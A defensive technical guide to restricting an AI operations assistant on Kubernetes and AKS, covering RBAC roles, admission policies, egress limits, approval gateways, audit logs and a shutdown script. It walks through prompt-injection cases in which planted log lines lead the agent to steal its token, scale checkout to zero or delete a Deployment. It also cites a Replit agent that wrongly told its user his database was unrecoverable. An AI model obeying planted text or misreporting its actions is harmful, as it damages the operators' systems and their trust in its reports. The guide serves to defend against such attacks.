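A limit on an assistant is dependable only if it still holds when an attacker chooses every command the assistant sends. In his framework for agents on Kubernetes, Podala Narasimha assumes that once planted text has worked, the attacker fully controls which tools the agent calls and with what arguments. Prompt instructions to leave production alone and filters for suspicious text may prevent some accidents, but they don't meet this standard. Withholding a permission does, because the API server refuses the request regardless of who chose it.

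Dana can apply the same test to each part of Lampwick's setup. She wants the assistant to investigate faults in `storefront` and `checkout` and to add copies of a program when the shop is busy. She is willing to do or approve everything else herself.

### A separate identity on a separate machine

The assistant needs its own identity, because if it used Dana's, any restriction on it would also stop her from making repairs. Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* ranks a service account used only by one program first among the ways to give that program rights. If Dana gave the rights to a namespace's default service account instead, every pod in that namespace that doesn't name another account would also get them.

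She creates a namespace called `agents` with a service account called `assistant`, then issues a token from her own terminal:

```sh
kubectl create token assistant -n agents --duration=8h
```

The token goes into a new kubeconfig and expires at the end of the day. According to Microsoft, on clusters that use Azure RBAC for Kubernetes permissions, an Entra identity can get rights from both Azure roles and Kubernetes RBAC, whereas a service account gets them only from Kubernetes RBAC. With a service account, Dana has only one set of rules to check.

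A separate kubeconfig for the assistant doesn't help much if Dana's own is on the same laptop. An attacker directing the assistant could use kubectl's option for choosing a kubeconfig to switch to her administrator's file. She should run the editor and AKS-MCP on another machine, such as a small Azure virtual machine, and never log in to Azure or the cluster there as herself. AKS-MCP still communicates over stdio, as its maintainers require, and can access Azure through a managed identity attached to the machine.

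### A role without Secrets or Deployment edits

The new service account has almost no rights until Dana binds a role to it:

```yaml
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: Role
metadata:
  name: assistant
  namespace: checkout
rules:
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["pods", "pods/log", "events", "services"]
  verbs: ["get", "list", "watch"]
- apiGroups: ["apps"]
  resources: ["deployments", "replicasets"]
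  verbs: ["get", "list", "watch"]
- apiGroups: ["apps"]
  resources: ["deployments/scale"]
  verbs: ["get", "update", "patch"]
---
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: RoleBinding
metadata:
  name: assistant
  namespace: checkout
subjects:
- kind: ServiceAccount
  name: assistant
  namespace: agents
roleRef:
  apiGroup: rbac.authorization.k8s.io
  kind: Role
  name: assistant
```

Dana repeats both objects in `storefront`. The role omits Secrets, `pods/exec`, token creation and RBAC objects, which Podala Narasimha also excludes because each leads directly to further rights. The Kubernetes documentation warns about two permissions that are easier to overlook. Anyone who can patch a Namespace can change its labels, which may loosen the rules on privileged pods or network traffic there. Anyone who controls admission webhooks, the external services that check requests, can read every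 object submitted to the cluster. Wildcards are also risky because they cover object types added later.

Dana will probably miss the permission to edit Deployments most. Her memory fix patched the checkout Deployment, which this role would not allow. But permission to edit Deployments, like permission to create pods, would give the assistant indirect access to the payment Secret. Podala Narasimha's list of exclusions doesn't mention editing Deployments. Restarts require the same permission, because `kubectl rollout restart` edits the Deployment's pod template. Access to `deployments/scale` lets the assistant change only the number of copies.

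| What the identity can do | Lampwick's role | Built-in `view` | Built-in `edit` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read pods, logs, events and Deployments | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read ConfigMaps, which hold programs' settings | No | Yes | Yes |
| Change the number of copies | Yes | No | Yes |
| Edit a Deployment's pod template | No | No | Yes |
| Run commands in a pod | No | No | Yes |
| Read Secrets | No | No | Yes |
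| Read or change RBAC objects | No | No | No |
| Gain rights over newly installed kinds of object | Only if Dana edits the role | If the new software adds rules to `view` | If the new software adds rules to `edit` |

If Dana didn't need the assistant to scale anything, `view` would be a reasonable choice and less work to maintain. Neither role lets the assistant list Helm packages, because Helm stores its records as Secrets by default. Both let it read any password that a program prints in its log or that a developer has typed directly into a Deployment.

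Lampwick will probably need several attempts to find the right permissions. *KubeGuard* (Sgan Cohen, Malul and colleagues, 2025) tested a tool that uses a language model to suggest roles from records of what a program has done. On two test applications, roles it created with GPT-4o had an F1 score of 1.00, meaning no missing or surplus permissions by the researchers' standard. When it trimmed existing roles, the score was 0.953. However, if an assistant read a Secret by mistake while the tool was recording, the suggested role could permit that from then on. KubeGuard leaves it to a person to review and apply its suggestions.

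### An Azure role for one cluster

An Azure role assignment can cover one resource, a resource group or a whole subscription. Dana gives the machine's managed identity the Reader role and names the cluster as its scope:

```sh
az role assignment create \
  --assignee-object-id <managed-identity-id> \
  --assignee-principal-type ServicePrincipal \
  --role Reader \
  --scope /subscriptions/<id>/resourceGroups/lampwick/providers/Microsoft.ContainerService/managedClusters/shop
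```

The assistant can now look up the cluster's version and node pools but can't resize or delete them, and it can't see the company's databases. It also can't use AKS's run-command feature to reach the cluster with administrator rights. The narrow scope makes troubleshooting harder, because the assistant can't see the nodes' virtual machines and load balancers, which belong to a separate resource group that AKS creates. If Dana wants help with network faults, she can give the assistant the Reader role on that group without granting it on the whole subscription.

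### An admission policy against deletion and scaling to zero

The role lets the assistant scale checkout to five copies, but also to none. An admission rule can tell these requests apart, and Kubernetes has a built-in way to write one, which Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* explains. An administrator writes conditions in a small expression language, and the API server evaluates them itself before storing a change:

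```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: assistant-limits
spec:
  matchConditions:
  - name: only-agents
    expression: "request.userInfo.username.startsWith('system:serviceaccount:agents:')"
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - resources: ["deployments", "deployments/scale"]
      operations: ["CREATE", "DELETE", "UPDATE"]
      apiGroups: ["apps"]
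      apiVersions: ["v1"]
  validations:
  - message: "the assistant cannot delete Deployments"
    expression: "request.operation != 'DELETE'"
  - message: "a Deployment needs at least one copy"
    expression: "request.operation == 'DELETE' || (has(object.spec.replicas) && object.spec.replicas >= 1)"
  failurePolicy: Fail
---
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicyBinding
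metadata:
  name: assistant-limits
spec:
  policyName: assistant-limits
  validationActions: ["Deny", "Audit"]
```

`matchConditions` restricts the policy to service accounts in `agents`, so it doesn't block Dana's deletions. The replica check skips deletions because a deletion request contains no new object to inspect. With `failurePolicy: Fail`, the API server rejects a request if it can't evaluate an expression. The policy has no effect without the binding at the end.

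`deployments/scale` needs its own entry in an admission policy because `kubectl scale` sends a different object from an ordinary edit, as Kyverno's *Restrict Scale* explains. Red Hat's developers missed this in two of their admission policies for groups of machines, according to a company bug report.

The expression for zero needs care too. Podala Narasimha gives a similar policy, but it accepts a request with no replica count. Kubernetes can leave that field out of a scale request when the number is zero, so his version may let through the request it was written to stop. Lampwick's version requires a number above zero. Dana should test it on a spare Deployment, using a dry run under the assistant's name:

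```sh
kubectl scale deployment test -n storefront --replicas=0 \
  --as=system:serviceaccount:agents:assistant --dry-run=server
```

The role already forbids deletion, so that part of the policy matters only if somebody later gives the assistant broader rights. Dana would then also have to cover other ways to get the same result. *Admission Webhooks*, part of the documentation for the autoscaling tool KEDA, describes limiting replica counts with separate rules for KEDA's own objects and for autoscalers, Deployments and ReplicaSets. If the assistant could edit an autoscaler, the autoscaler would change the number of replicas under its own identity, so the policy above wouldn't apply.

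### Outbound network limits

An attacker who can't change the cluster may still want to copy data out of it. In an example for agents that run in pods, Podala Narasimha blocks all outbound traffic except to a short list of destinations. He identifies them by hostname because the addresses behind a hostname change. Lampwick can do the same for its virtual machine with a firewall or proxy that permits traffic only to the cluster's API server, Azure's login and management addresses, the model's provider and the site that hosts its code.

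Limiting outbound traffic to permitted destinations stops kubectl from sending a token to an unknown server, but it doesn't control whose account receives data at a permitted destination. An attacker with an account on a permitted code host could try to have the assistant upload logs there. Podala Narasimha's sample policy also lets the agent look up any hostname, and attackers can hide data in the names. Limiting lookups to the permitted names would prevent most of this.

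### Extra rights for fifteen minutes

Some repairs, such as restarting checkout, need more access than the daily role allows. Dana could widen the role and narrow it again afterwards, but Kubernetes role bindings don't expire and she might forget. It is safer to create a second service account, `assistant-repair`, with permission to edit Deployments in one namespace. When a repair requires it, she gives the assistant a 15-minute token for that account, and the assistant loses the extra access when the token expires.

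The daily role can't create tokens, so the assistant can't raise its own privileges. The admission policy also covers the repair account, because that account also belongs to `agents`. But during those 15 minutes, the assistant can access the namespace's Secrets by editing a Deployment. Dana should start a new conversation first, so that planted text from an earlier log isn't already in the model's context.

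Microsoft limits its own support staff on AKS in a similar way. Their access to a customer's cluster is active only while a support ticket is open, and it doesn't let them change permissions.

### Observing, proposing and acting

The assistant doesn't need write access for most repairs. Podala Narasimha divides tools into those that observe, those that propose a change and those that act directly. A proposal is usually a pull request, a suggested edit to files in a shared code repository. In GitOps, the repository holds the cluster's intended state, and a program such as Argo CD or Flux applies each change that somebody has accepted.

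For the memory fix, the assistant would open a pull request containing this edit:

```diff
-            memory: 256Mi
+            memory: 512Mi
```

In a pull request, Dana sees the old and new values side by side, and she can restore the previous version if the change makes things worse. The assistant's account must be able to open pull requests but not accept them. Otherwise an attacker could use the rights of Argo CD or Flux, which are usually much broader than the assistant's. The admission policy doesn't check these changes, because the request comes from Argo CD or Flux. Lampwick could extend the rule against zero replicas to cover that program too.

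Podala Narasimha would let assistants do more in test systems than in production:

| Kind of action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person accepts the change |
| Act | Automatic | Automatic, with a notification | Needs approval |
| Delete | Needs approval | Needs approval | Forbidden |

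When an action needs approval, a gateway between the assistant and its MCP servers can hold the call until a person reviews it. The reviewer sees who requested the call, the reason, the full arguments and a preview of the result. The gateway then ties the approval to a hash, a short code calculated from the tool's name and arguments. If the assistant changes even one character of these afterwards, the hash no longer matches and the gateway refuses the call. The approval also expires, so nobody can reuse it later.

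The hash protects only what the arguments contain. If Dana approves `apply -f deployment.yaml`, the assistant could change the file before the command runs, because the hash covers the name and not the contents. A command that doesn't name a cluster could run on the wrong one. The approved call should therefore include both the cluster and the complete change:

```json
{
  "tool": "k8s_scale",
  "arguments": {
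    "cluster": "shop",
    "namespace": "checkout",
    "deployment": "checkout",
    "replicas": 5
  }
}
```

AKS-MCP's maintainers don't support putting the server behind a gateway, so Lampwick would need a different server for this kind of approval. With AKS-MCP, Lampwick has to rely on pull requests, the 15-minute token and the editor's own prompts.

### The planted log line meets each layer

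Suppose an intruder controls one of Theo's programs in `storefront` and plants the line that exploited CVE-2026-47250 in mcp-server-kubernetes. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-47250 Detail*, the intruder might need only limited access to the program's code. Suppose also that Lampwick runs a vulnerable version of that server on the assistant's machine, and the model follows the line. On another day, the intruder plants an instruction for the assistant to free up capacity by scaling checkout to zero, an attack Podala Narasimha also works through.

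| Layer | Line that steals the token | Line that scales checkout to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identity | The thief gets the assistant's token, which lasts up to eight hours, instead of Dana's | No effect |
| Role | The stolen token can't read Secrets or change other namespaces | No effect, because the role allows scaling |
| Azure role | No effect, because the token isn't valid for Azure | No effect |
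| Admission policy | The thief can't scale anything to zero | The API server rejects the request |
| Outbound limits | The connection to the attacker's server fails | No effect |
| Approval | Probably no effect, because the command looks like a read | Dana sees the zero and can refuse |

The outbound limit is the only layer that stops the theft. If it fails, the thief can read logs in two namespaces and reduce checkout to one copy. That could slow sales, but it wouldn't expose the payment key unless a log contained it. With Dana's token, the thief would have had cluster-admin access. The admission policy still applies if the thief contacts the API server directly from another computer, but a check inside the MCP server would not.

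Podala Narasimha adds a defence before any of these. One agent reads the logs but cannot change anything, while another plans the repairs and sees only the first agent's summary. This should make it harder for a planted command to reach the planner, but a planted false diagnosis, like those in Pasquini and colleagues' experiment, could still survive in the summary.

### What Podala Narasimha's framework adds

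*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, October 2026) arranges these controls in seven layers: identity, authorisation and admission, isolation of running code, network, tool calls, data and secrets, and detection. Approvals and spending limits apply across all of them.

He matches the layers to ten threats. Seven apply directly to Lampwick: planted instructions, harmful arguments to permitted tools, confused deputies, tampered tools, data theft, runaway repairs and actions that nobody can trace. The other three are malicious code written by the agent, false entries in its long-term memory, and agents that impersonate each other. In his assessment, each threat has at least two layers against it. Against tampered tools, for example, the gateway records a hash of each tool's description and blocks the server if the description changes, while the network rules stop the server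 from sending data to an unlisted address.

Most of the design works on any cloud, but he finds important differences between the three large managed services:

| Need | EKS | AKS | GKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud identity for a pod | EKS Pod Identity or IAM roles for service accounts | Entra Workload ID | Workload Identity Federation |
| Isolation for code the agent writes | The customer installs it | Each pod in a small virtual machine, on Azure Linux nodes only | Managed service for agent sandboxes |
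| Outbound rules by hostname | Needs the Cilium network software or a proxy | Paid add-on | Built in with Dataplane V2, up to 50 addresses per hostname |

The framework is a preprint by a single independent researcher, who reports no measurements of how many attacks it stops or how much it slows an agent down. He also reports no attempt to break the sample policies, which may explain the loophole for scaling to zero. He proposes suitable tests, including one that disables the upper layers to see whether a lower one works on its own. Until somebody runs them, the best reason to accept the design is that most of its parts are established Kubernetes controls. The *Rebooting Microreboot* simulations somewhat support limiting what agents can do, but they tested a different system.

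### Approval fatigue and slower repairs

Approval fatigue remains a risk in this setup. Podala Narasimha suggests counting approvals per incident but has no figures yet. His division of tools should help, because reads and pull requests run without a prompt. If Dana's assistant makes 60 calls during an outage and only one changes production directly, she has one command to read. But she could easily become just as careless with pull requests, which no permission setting can prevent.

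A restricted assistant is also less useful in an emergency. Podala Narasimha concedes that approvals delay repairs and that network limits stop an agent from looking up documentation. If checkout goes down at three in the morning, Dana may not want to wait for a pull request, and the GitOps program may be broken too. She can still run the assistant's suggested command from her laptop under her own login. The delay seems acceptable because agents in the SRE-Marathon test rarely finished a repair while the fault was still active.

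### Permitted actions can still be wrong

None of these layers can check whether a permitted change is a good idea. The assistant might add copies of checkout when the real fault is an overloaded database, and the extra copies would open more connections and worsen the overload. Podala Narasimha describes an agent that keeps restarting a program for a similar reason. He would limit the number of changes an agent can make to one object, and hand the incident to a person after repeated failures or when a change doesn't improve the original alert. He considers runaway repairs the most likely harm because they need no attacker. The large share of accidents in Wang and colleagues' catalogue is consistent with this view.

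A limit of this kind has to run outside the assistant. Lampwick's admission policy can't enforce it, because the API server evaluates each request without counting earlier ones. Dana can at least use the policy to raise checkout's minimum from one copy to two and to set a maximum.

### Logs still go to the model's provider

The assistant has to send what it reads to a model, so the network rules must allow that connection. When it reads a log, customers' delivery notes would leave the cluster with the rest of the text. A private network link to the provider keeps them off the public internet, but the provider still receives them. Removing personal data and passwords before the assistant reads a log is more effective, but AKS-MCP returns kubectl's output, so Lampwick would have to clean the logs at their source.

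A company could keep its data in-house by running the model on its own machines, but the results may be worse. In Sgan Cohen and colleagues' tests, the self-hostable Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.808 at trimming roles, well below GPT-4o. Both models are old by late 2026, so the gap may be different for newer ones.

### A policy engine that became a confused deputy

Companies that need more complex rules often install a policy engine, a separate program that checks requests to the API server. Cohen, a researcher at Akamai, found a flaw in Kyverno, one of the most popular policy engines. The flaw, which received the maximum severity score of 10, let a user with rights in only one namespace read data from the rest of the cluster.

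Kyverno policies can look up information through the Kubernetes API using Kyverno's own broad permissions. Before each lookup, Kyverno checked that the address belonged to a namespace the policy's author could use. But it read the address as a file path, while the program that sent the request read it as a URL. An attacker could therefore put the permitted namespace in a part of the address that had no effect on the request. mcp-server-kubernetes had a similar fault, in which a filter and kubectl interpreted the same text differently.

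Cohen demonstrated the attack on a small test cluster. A user who could write policies and ConfigMaps in one namespace retrieved a ConfigMap from `kube-system`, where Kubernetes keeps its core components. The user's policy was designed to reject a request, and Kyverno included the stolen data in the error message. Kyverno 1.19.2 fixes the flaw. Akamai found vulnerable copies in 4% of the enterprise networks it monitors.

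The attacker needed permission to write Kyverno policies. A role like Lampwick's doesn't include that permission, but a role with a wildcard for all resources would have gained it as soon as someone installed Kyverno. Lampwick's admission policy runs inside the API server, so it doesn't need another program with broad rights. A company that needs Kyverno has to treat it as an identity an attacker could use, and install its security updates as promptly as the cluster's.

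## Can an investigator tell afterwards who did what?

At 02:14, Lampwick's checkout Deployment disappears, and the shop can't take payments until Dana restores it. Suppose this happens before she has given the assistant its own identity, so AKS-MCP is running on her laptop in read-write mode under her login. She is working on another fault with the assistant's help at the time. She may have typed the deletion herself in the wrong terminal, she may have asked the assistant for something that it carried out as a deletion, or the assistant may have followed text that somebody planted in a log.

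Lampwick needs to know which, because planted text would mean that an intruder controls one of its programs and may try again.

### Four records, each with gaps

| Record | What it can show about the deletion | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's conversation log | Dana's request, the text the model read and the tool calls it wrote | Commands Dana typed in her own terminal |
| The MCP server's log or telemetry | Usually the tool's name, the time and whether the call succeeded | Dana's request and the text the model read |
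| Azure's activity and sign-in logs | Changes to the cluster as an Azure resource, and when an identity signed in | Requests inside the cluster, including this deletion |
| The Kubernetes audit log | The identity, the action, the object and the time | The prompt, and whether a person or a model chose the command |

Azure collects the activity log automatically and for free, but it covers each resource only "as seen from outside that resource", according to Microsoft. It would show that someone deleted the whole cluster, but not that someone deleted a Deployment inside it.

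Only the conversation log can separate Dana's request from planted text. If she had all the records, she might piece together a sequence like this:

| Time | Record | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 02:12:31 | Conversation log | Dana asks why the web pages are slow |
| 02:13:02 | Audit log | Dana's identity reads the log of a pod in `storefront` |
| 02:13:03 | Conversation log | The log contains a line describing the checkout Deployment as a leftover copy that is safe to remove |
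| 02:14:06 | Conversation log | The model calls `call_kubectl` to delete the Deployment |
| 02:14:07 | Audit log | Dana's identity deletes the Deployment |

This would be strong evidence of planted text, though not proof, since the model might have made the same mistake without that line. An investigator could rerun the conversation on a test cluster several times, with and without the line, much as Wang and colleagues did with their control versions. Asking the assistant why it deleted the Deployment is less useful, because its answer may be wrong. Replit's agent, for example, told its user that he couldn't recover his database, and he then recovered it.

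Investigators can search conversation logs if the application keeps them. In Good First Issue's *Feature request* (2026), a developer describes scanning 30 days of transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and matching each command to its result. The 686 sessions contained 193 Azure Kubernetes Service commands, of which 81 downloaded cluster credentials and 61 used Azure's run-command feature. This is one person's unchecked count, but it suggests that an assistant may download credentials routinely, so a download isn't suspicious by itself.

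The transcripts are usually stored on the user's computer, where any program with the user's rights can alter them, including an assistant that can edit files. Lampwick would need to copy them regularly to storage that neither Dana's everyday login nor the assistant can change.

### How to read a Kubernetes audit event

The API server writes the audit log, and a policy sets how much it records about each kind of request. Kubernetes' *Auditing* describes four levels. `None` records nothing. `Metadata` records who made the request, when, and what it was for. `Request` adds the contents the client sent, and `RequestResponse` also adds the reply. The first policy rule that matches a request determines its level.

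For a deletion, `Metadata` is nearly always enough. If the assistant had scaled checkout to zero instead, an event at that level would show that Dana's identity changed the number of copies, but not the new number. Logging at higher levels is risky because recording the reply to a request for a Secret would copy the password into the log. Kubernetes's sample policy therefore keeps Secrets at `Metadata`. On AKS, Microsoft runs the API server and sets the policy, so Lampwick can only choose which logs to keep.

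One request can also produce several events, because the API server can record it at different stages. `RequestReceived` marks the request's arrival, and `ResponseComplete` marks the end of the reply. `ResponseStarted` appears only for long-running requests, such as watching for changes, and `Panic` marks a crash while the server was handling the request. Events from the same request share an audit ID, and an investigator who counts log lines instead of these IDs could count one deletion twice.

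The event for the checkout Deployment might look like this, with some fields omitted:

```json
{
  "level": "Metadata",
  "auditID": "8c1f6a52-7d0e-4b8e-9a43-2f5f0d6f7b11",
  "stage": "ResponseComplete",
  "verb": "delete",
  "user": { "username": "dana@lampwick.example" },
  "sourceIPs": ["203.0.113.24"],
  "userAgent": "kubectl/v1.36.0 (darwin/arm64)",
  "objectRef": {
    "resource": "deployments",
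    "namespace": "checkout",
    "name": "checkout"
  },
  "responseStatus": { "code": 200 },
  "requestReceivedTimestamp": "2026-10-05T02:14:07.318204Z"
}
```

| Field | Meaning | How far to rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| `user` | The identity the API server authenticated | Reliable for the credential, but not for who or what used it |
| `impersonatedUser` | The person in whose name the sender acted; absent here | As reliable as the program that supplied the name |
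| `userAgent` | The client program's description of itself | Any client can put false text here |
| `sourceIPs` | The addresses the request came through | The client can invent all but the last |
| `verb` and `objectRef` | The action and the object | Reliable, but a request to list Secrets doesn't name each one |
| `responseStatus` | The result; 200 means success | Reliable for the request, but not for what happened to the pods afterwards |

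The warnings about the user agent and the addresses come from Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver Audit Configuration (v1)*. They reveal a weakness in a sample query from Microsoft, which displays the first address in the list. An attacker could put a false address there by adding it to a request, so Dana should look at the last address instead, though that may belong to a proxy.

None of these fields helps identify who made the deletion at 02:14. AKS-MCP runs kubectl on Dana's laptop with her credential, so the event would look almost identical if she had typed the command herself. Her terminal's command history might help a little, because it doesn't record commands from AKS-MCP. But she can edit that file, and so can any process running under her account.

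Red Hat's server might make the connected AI application easier to identify. Its code, as reproduced by Glama, can build a user agent from the application's name and version. If the server passes that user agent on to the API server, the audit event would contain the application's name instead of kubectl's. However, an attacker could still copy the name or leave it out.

The audit log also has gaps that none of its fields show. When someone opens a shell in a pod, the log records the start of the session but not the commands typed in it. A command sent directly to a node's kubelet, as in Helton's research, doesn't pass through the API server, so the audit log doesn't record it. If the API server sends its audit log to another system in batches, it holds up to 10,000 events by default and drops any that don't fit, according to Kubernetes.

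### On AKS, the cheaper log leaves out reads

Lampwick may have no audit log to search. Microsoft's *Monitor and query Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) apiserver requests* states that AKS doesn't enable audit logging by default. An administrator has to create a diagnostic setting that sends the log to a destination, usually a Log Analytics workspace, Azure's searchable log store. If Dana creates one the morning after the deletion, it won't recover the events from the night before.

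The setting offers two categories of audit log. `kube-audit` contains every audit event, while `kube-audit-admin` leaves out `get` and `list` requests. Microsoft recommends `kube-audit-admin` because Kubernetes' own components constantly read from the API server, and logging all those reads is expensive.

With `kube-audit-admin`, Dana would still see the deletion, but not whether the assistant had read the payment provider's key a minute earlier, because reading a Secret is a `get` or `list` request, which that log omits. She would also lose the entry at 02:13:02 showing that somebody had just read a log in `storefront`. The recommendation makes sense for finding out who changed a cluster, but it removes much of the evidence about what an assistant read and what may have influenced it.

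Lampwick could store some reads without storing the whole log. Microsoft (2025) shows how to send `kube-audit` to an Event Hub, a service that passes streams of data to other programs. One of those programs could then keep only what Lampwick needs, such as requests for Secrets and all requests from the assistant's identity. Microsoft also offers a cheaper storage tier for the full log. Lampwick's cluster is small enough that storing all of `kube-audit` may be affordable anyway.

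To find the deletion, Dana could adapt one of the sample queries from Microsoft:

```kusto
AKSAuditAdmin
| where ObjectRef.resource == "deployments"
| where ObjectRef.namespace == "checkout"
| where Verb == "delete"
| project TimeGenerated, User, SourceIps, UserAgent
```

AKS-MCP can also run searches like this, using a tool that queries control plane logs. Dana should be careful about using it here, because the assistant may have taken the actions under investigation, and an attacker can plant instructions in a user agent string as easily as in a container log.

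### What each login method reveals

The answer to the 02:14 question depends heavily on the identity that kubectl was using:

| Login used for the deletion | Name in the audit event | What it settles | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's CLI session | Dana | Someone or something used Dana's login | Whether she or the assistant sent the command |
| Service principal shared with the deployment pipeline | The application | The command didn't use Dana's own login | Whether the pipeline or the assistant sent it, and for whom |
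| Managed identity of the assistant's machine | The managed identity | The token came from a machine with that identity | Which program on the machine requested it |
| Workload identity with its own service account | The assistant's service account | The command used the assistant's credential | Who asked for it |
| Impersonation through a shared server | The server and Dana | The server acted in Dana's name | Whether the server supplied the right name |
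| Local admin certificate | A generic administrator | Very little | Which of the certificate's holders used it |

With workload identity, the Kubernetes log contains the service account's name and Azure's logs contain the managed identity's name. An investigator has to know that both names belong to the assistant.

Giving the assistant its own identity would help Lampwick most. If the audit event named `system:serviceaccount:agents:assistant`, Dana could rule out a slip in her own terminal, unless she had borrowed the assistant's token. Recent versions of Kubernetes also record an identifier for each service account token when the API server issues it and when someone uses it, so she could tell whether the deletion used the token she had issued that evening or an older one.

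Impersonation is the only method in the table that records both parties in one event, which is one reason Podala Narasimha recommends it for agents that act on a user's behalf. It would be especially useful if Theo shared the server, because an investigator could tell his requests from Dana's in the log.

The server uses the same credential to send commands Dana requested and commands triggered by an instruction planted in a log, so no login method can distinguish them.

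Sometimes the name in the event belongs to a program that was completing an action someone else started. If the assistant had deleted the `checkout` namespace, the namespace controller would have removed the Deployment, and the event for the Deployment would contain the controller's name. Dana would have to search for the earlier deletion of the namespace. If Argo CD removed the Deployment because someone had accepted a pull request, she would have to look in the code repository's history. AKS-MCP can also run kubectl through Azure's run-command feature, in which case the request comes from a temporary pod inside the cluster instead of from the laptop. The activity log should then contain the run-command operation and the Azure identity that started it.

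### Joining the records with a trace identifier

Dana could match the conversation log to the audit log by time, username and object. That works for one deletion on a quiet night, but it would work badly on a shared server where several people's assistants read the same pods in the same second.

A trace identifier solves this by giving every record of a request the same number. The usual format is `traceparent`, a web standard. An AI application can place it in the metadata of a tool call, as Model Context Protocol documents:

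```json
"_meta": {
  "traceparent": "00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4737-00f067aa0ba902b7-01"
}
```

According to Google Cloud, `00` is the version of the format, the long number identifies the whole trace, the shorter number identifies the step that made this call, and the final `01` means the caller is recording the trace. Companies often record only a small sample of traces to save money. A sample is enough for finding slow programs but not for an audit, because the one request that matters could be missing.

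In a complete chain, the editor would create the identifier when Dana pressed Enter and store it with her prompt. The MCP server would record it with the tool call and pass it to the API server in a header. Podala Narasimha proposes such a chain, which runs from the original alert to the API server's audit event and includes any approval, but he doesn't report having built one.

Current software supports parts of it. The MCP server from Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, accepts the identifier from a tool call and records the tool's name and the session. *AKS-MCP* can send traces to a collector of the user's choice, but its README doesn't mention accepting an identifier from the editor. Red Hat's server can also produce traces, but Glama's *OpenTelemetry Observability* states that the feature is off by default and lists the details recorded for each call as the tool's name, success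 or failure, duration and errors. A tool name like `pods_delete` shows what kind of action was requested, but `call_kubectl` wouldn't even show whether the command was a read or a deletion.

The chain then breaks at kubectl. The API server can accept a `traceparent` header, but *KEP-647*, the Kubernetes design document for the feature, says no tool makes it easy to add one. Its example uses a hand-built web request instead of an ordinary kubectl command. The API server's traces are also separate from its audit log, and the standard audit event has no field for a trace identifier.

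The API server returns the audit ID in a header of each reply. An MCP server that calls the API directly could save that ID with the tool call and the trace identifier, so an investigator could go from Dana's prompt to the exact audit event without comparing times. AKS-MCP receives only kubectl's printed output, so matching by time remains the practical method there.

### Stored prompts contain customer data and passwords

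A full transcript of Dana's session is the best record of who did what, but also the riskiest to keep, because it could contain customers' delivery notes, the database password and her remarks about colleagues. Anyone who can read the transcripts could then get the password without any rights in the cluster.

Logs detailed enough to help an investigator can also expose secrets. Azure API Management, a gateway that can sit in front of MCP servers, doesn't store the arguments and results of tool calls by default. Microsoft warns that they can include prompts, customer data and secrets, and advises companies to enable this logging only where they need it. Microsoft's *Use Azure CLI to manage sensitive information* adds that some `az` commands print keys and passwords, which can end up in log files. Recent versions of `az` display a warning when they detect a secret in the output of certain commands,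 but the warning doesn't keep the secret out of the output.

AKS-MCP collects telemetry unless users set `AKS_MCP_COLLECT_TELEMETRY` to `false`. According to NewReleases, version 0.0.16 added telemetry for `call_az` and began cleaning the recorded commands so that they don't leak secrets. This precaution is sensible, but it can also remove details that an investigator needs. The README doesn't specify the telemetry's contents or retention period, so Lampwick shouldn't count on it as evidence.

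A common compromise is to store the arguments of tool calls and discard the results. These records would show that the assistant sent the deletion at 02:14, but they would omit any planted text that arrived in the results, which an investigator needs to tell an attack from a mistake. Lampwick would do better to keep full transcripts for a short time, perhaps 30 days, in storage that few people can read, and to keep the audit log for longer. It should also tell staff that it stores their conversations with the assistant.

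### Alerts that suit an assistant

An assistant with its own identity is easier to monitor than a person, because its work is more repetitive. Podala Narasimha suggests building a baseline from the audit log and alerting when the assistant uses a new verb, enters a new namespace or sends requests at an unusual rate. If the assistant shares Dana's login, her work would set off most of these alerts.

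He also calls a burst of refused calls a strong sign of an attempted prompt injection. The reasoning is sound, since an attacker who doesn't know the assistant's permissions will probably run into them. But a model can also produce a burst by retrying a command after an honest mistake, so an alert should prompt someone to read the conversation before drawing conclusions. This query finds the bursts:

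```kusto
AKSAudit
| where User.username startswith "system:serviceaccount:agents:"
| where ResponseStatus.code in (403, 422)
| summarize Refused = count() by bin(TimeGenerated, 5m)
| where Refused > 10
```

The query searches `AKSAudit`, the table for the full log, because the smaller log omits all reads, including refused ones. Requests refused by RBAC return code 403, but Lampwick's admission policy against scaling to zero returns 422 by default, so a query for 403 alone would miss the attempt to close the shop. Dana should adjust the starting threshold of ten after a few weeks.

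Attempts to read Secrets warrant a separate alert. The role Dana wrote for the assistant doesn't give it access to Secrets, so even one refused attempt is worth investigating.

An intruder may also try to remove evidence. Kubernetes keeps short-lived notes called Events, such as a report that a container has crashed, and anyone with the right permission can delete them. Elastic, which sells security software, has a detection rule called *Azure AKS Kubernetes Events Deleted* that looks for such deletions in the audit log. Elastic warns against silencing false alarms by ignoring every account whose name starts with `system:`, as the assistant's does, because that would also hide service accounts that an attacker has taken over.

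These alerts arrive after the event, often by several minutes. They can shorten an intrusion, but they wouldn't have saved the checkout Deployment.

### Shutting the assistant off

Once Dana suspects an attack, she needs to stop the assistant quickly. Podala Narasimha recommends a single rehearsed action that revokes the agent's identity, stops its program, cuts off its network access and ends its sessions with the gateway. For the restricted setup from the previous section, the identity part could be a short script:

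```sh
kubectl delete rolebinding assistant -n checkout
kubectl delete rolebinding assistant -n storefront
kubectl delete serviceaccount assistant assistant-repair -n agents
az role assignment delete --assignee <managed-identity-id> \
  --role Reader --scope <cluster-resource-id>
```

She would also close the editor and disconnect the assistant's virtual machine from the network. She shouldn't delete the machine yet, because its disk may hold the only copy of the conversation.

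Closing the programs isn't enough if someone has copied a token. A service can check a token's signature and expiry time without contacting the login service to confirm that the account still exists, so blocking or deleting an account prevents new tokens but doesn't necessarily cancel those already issued.

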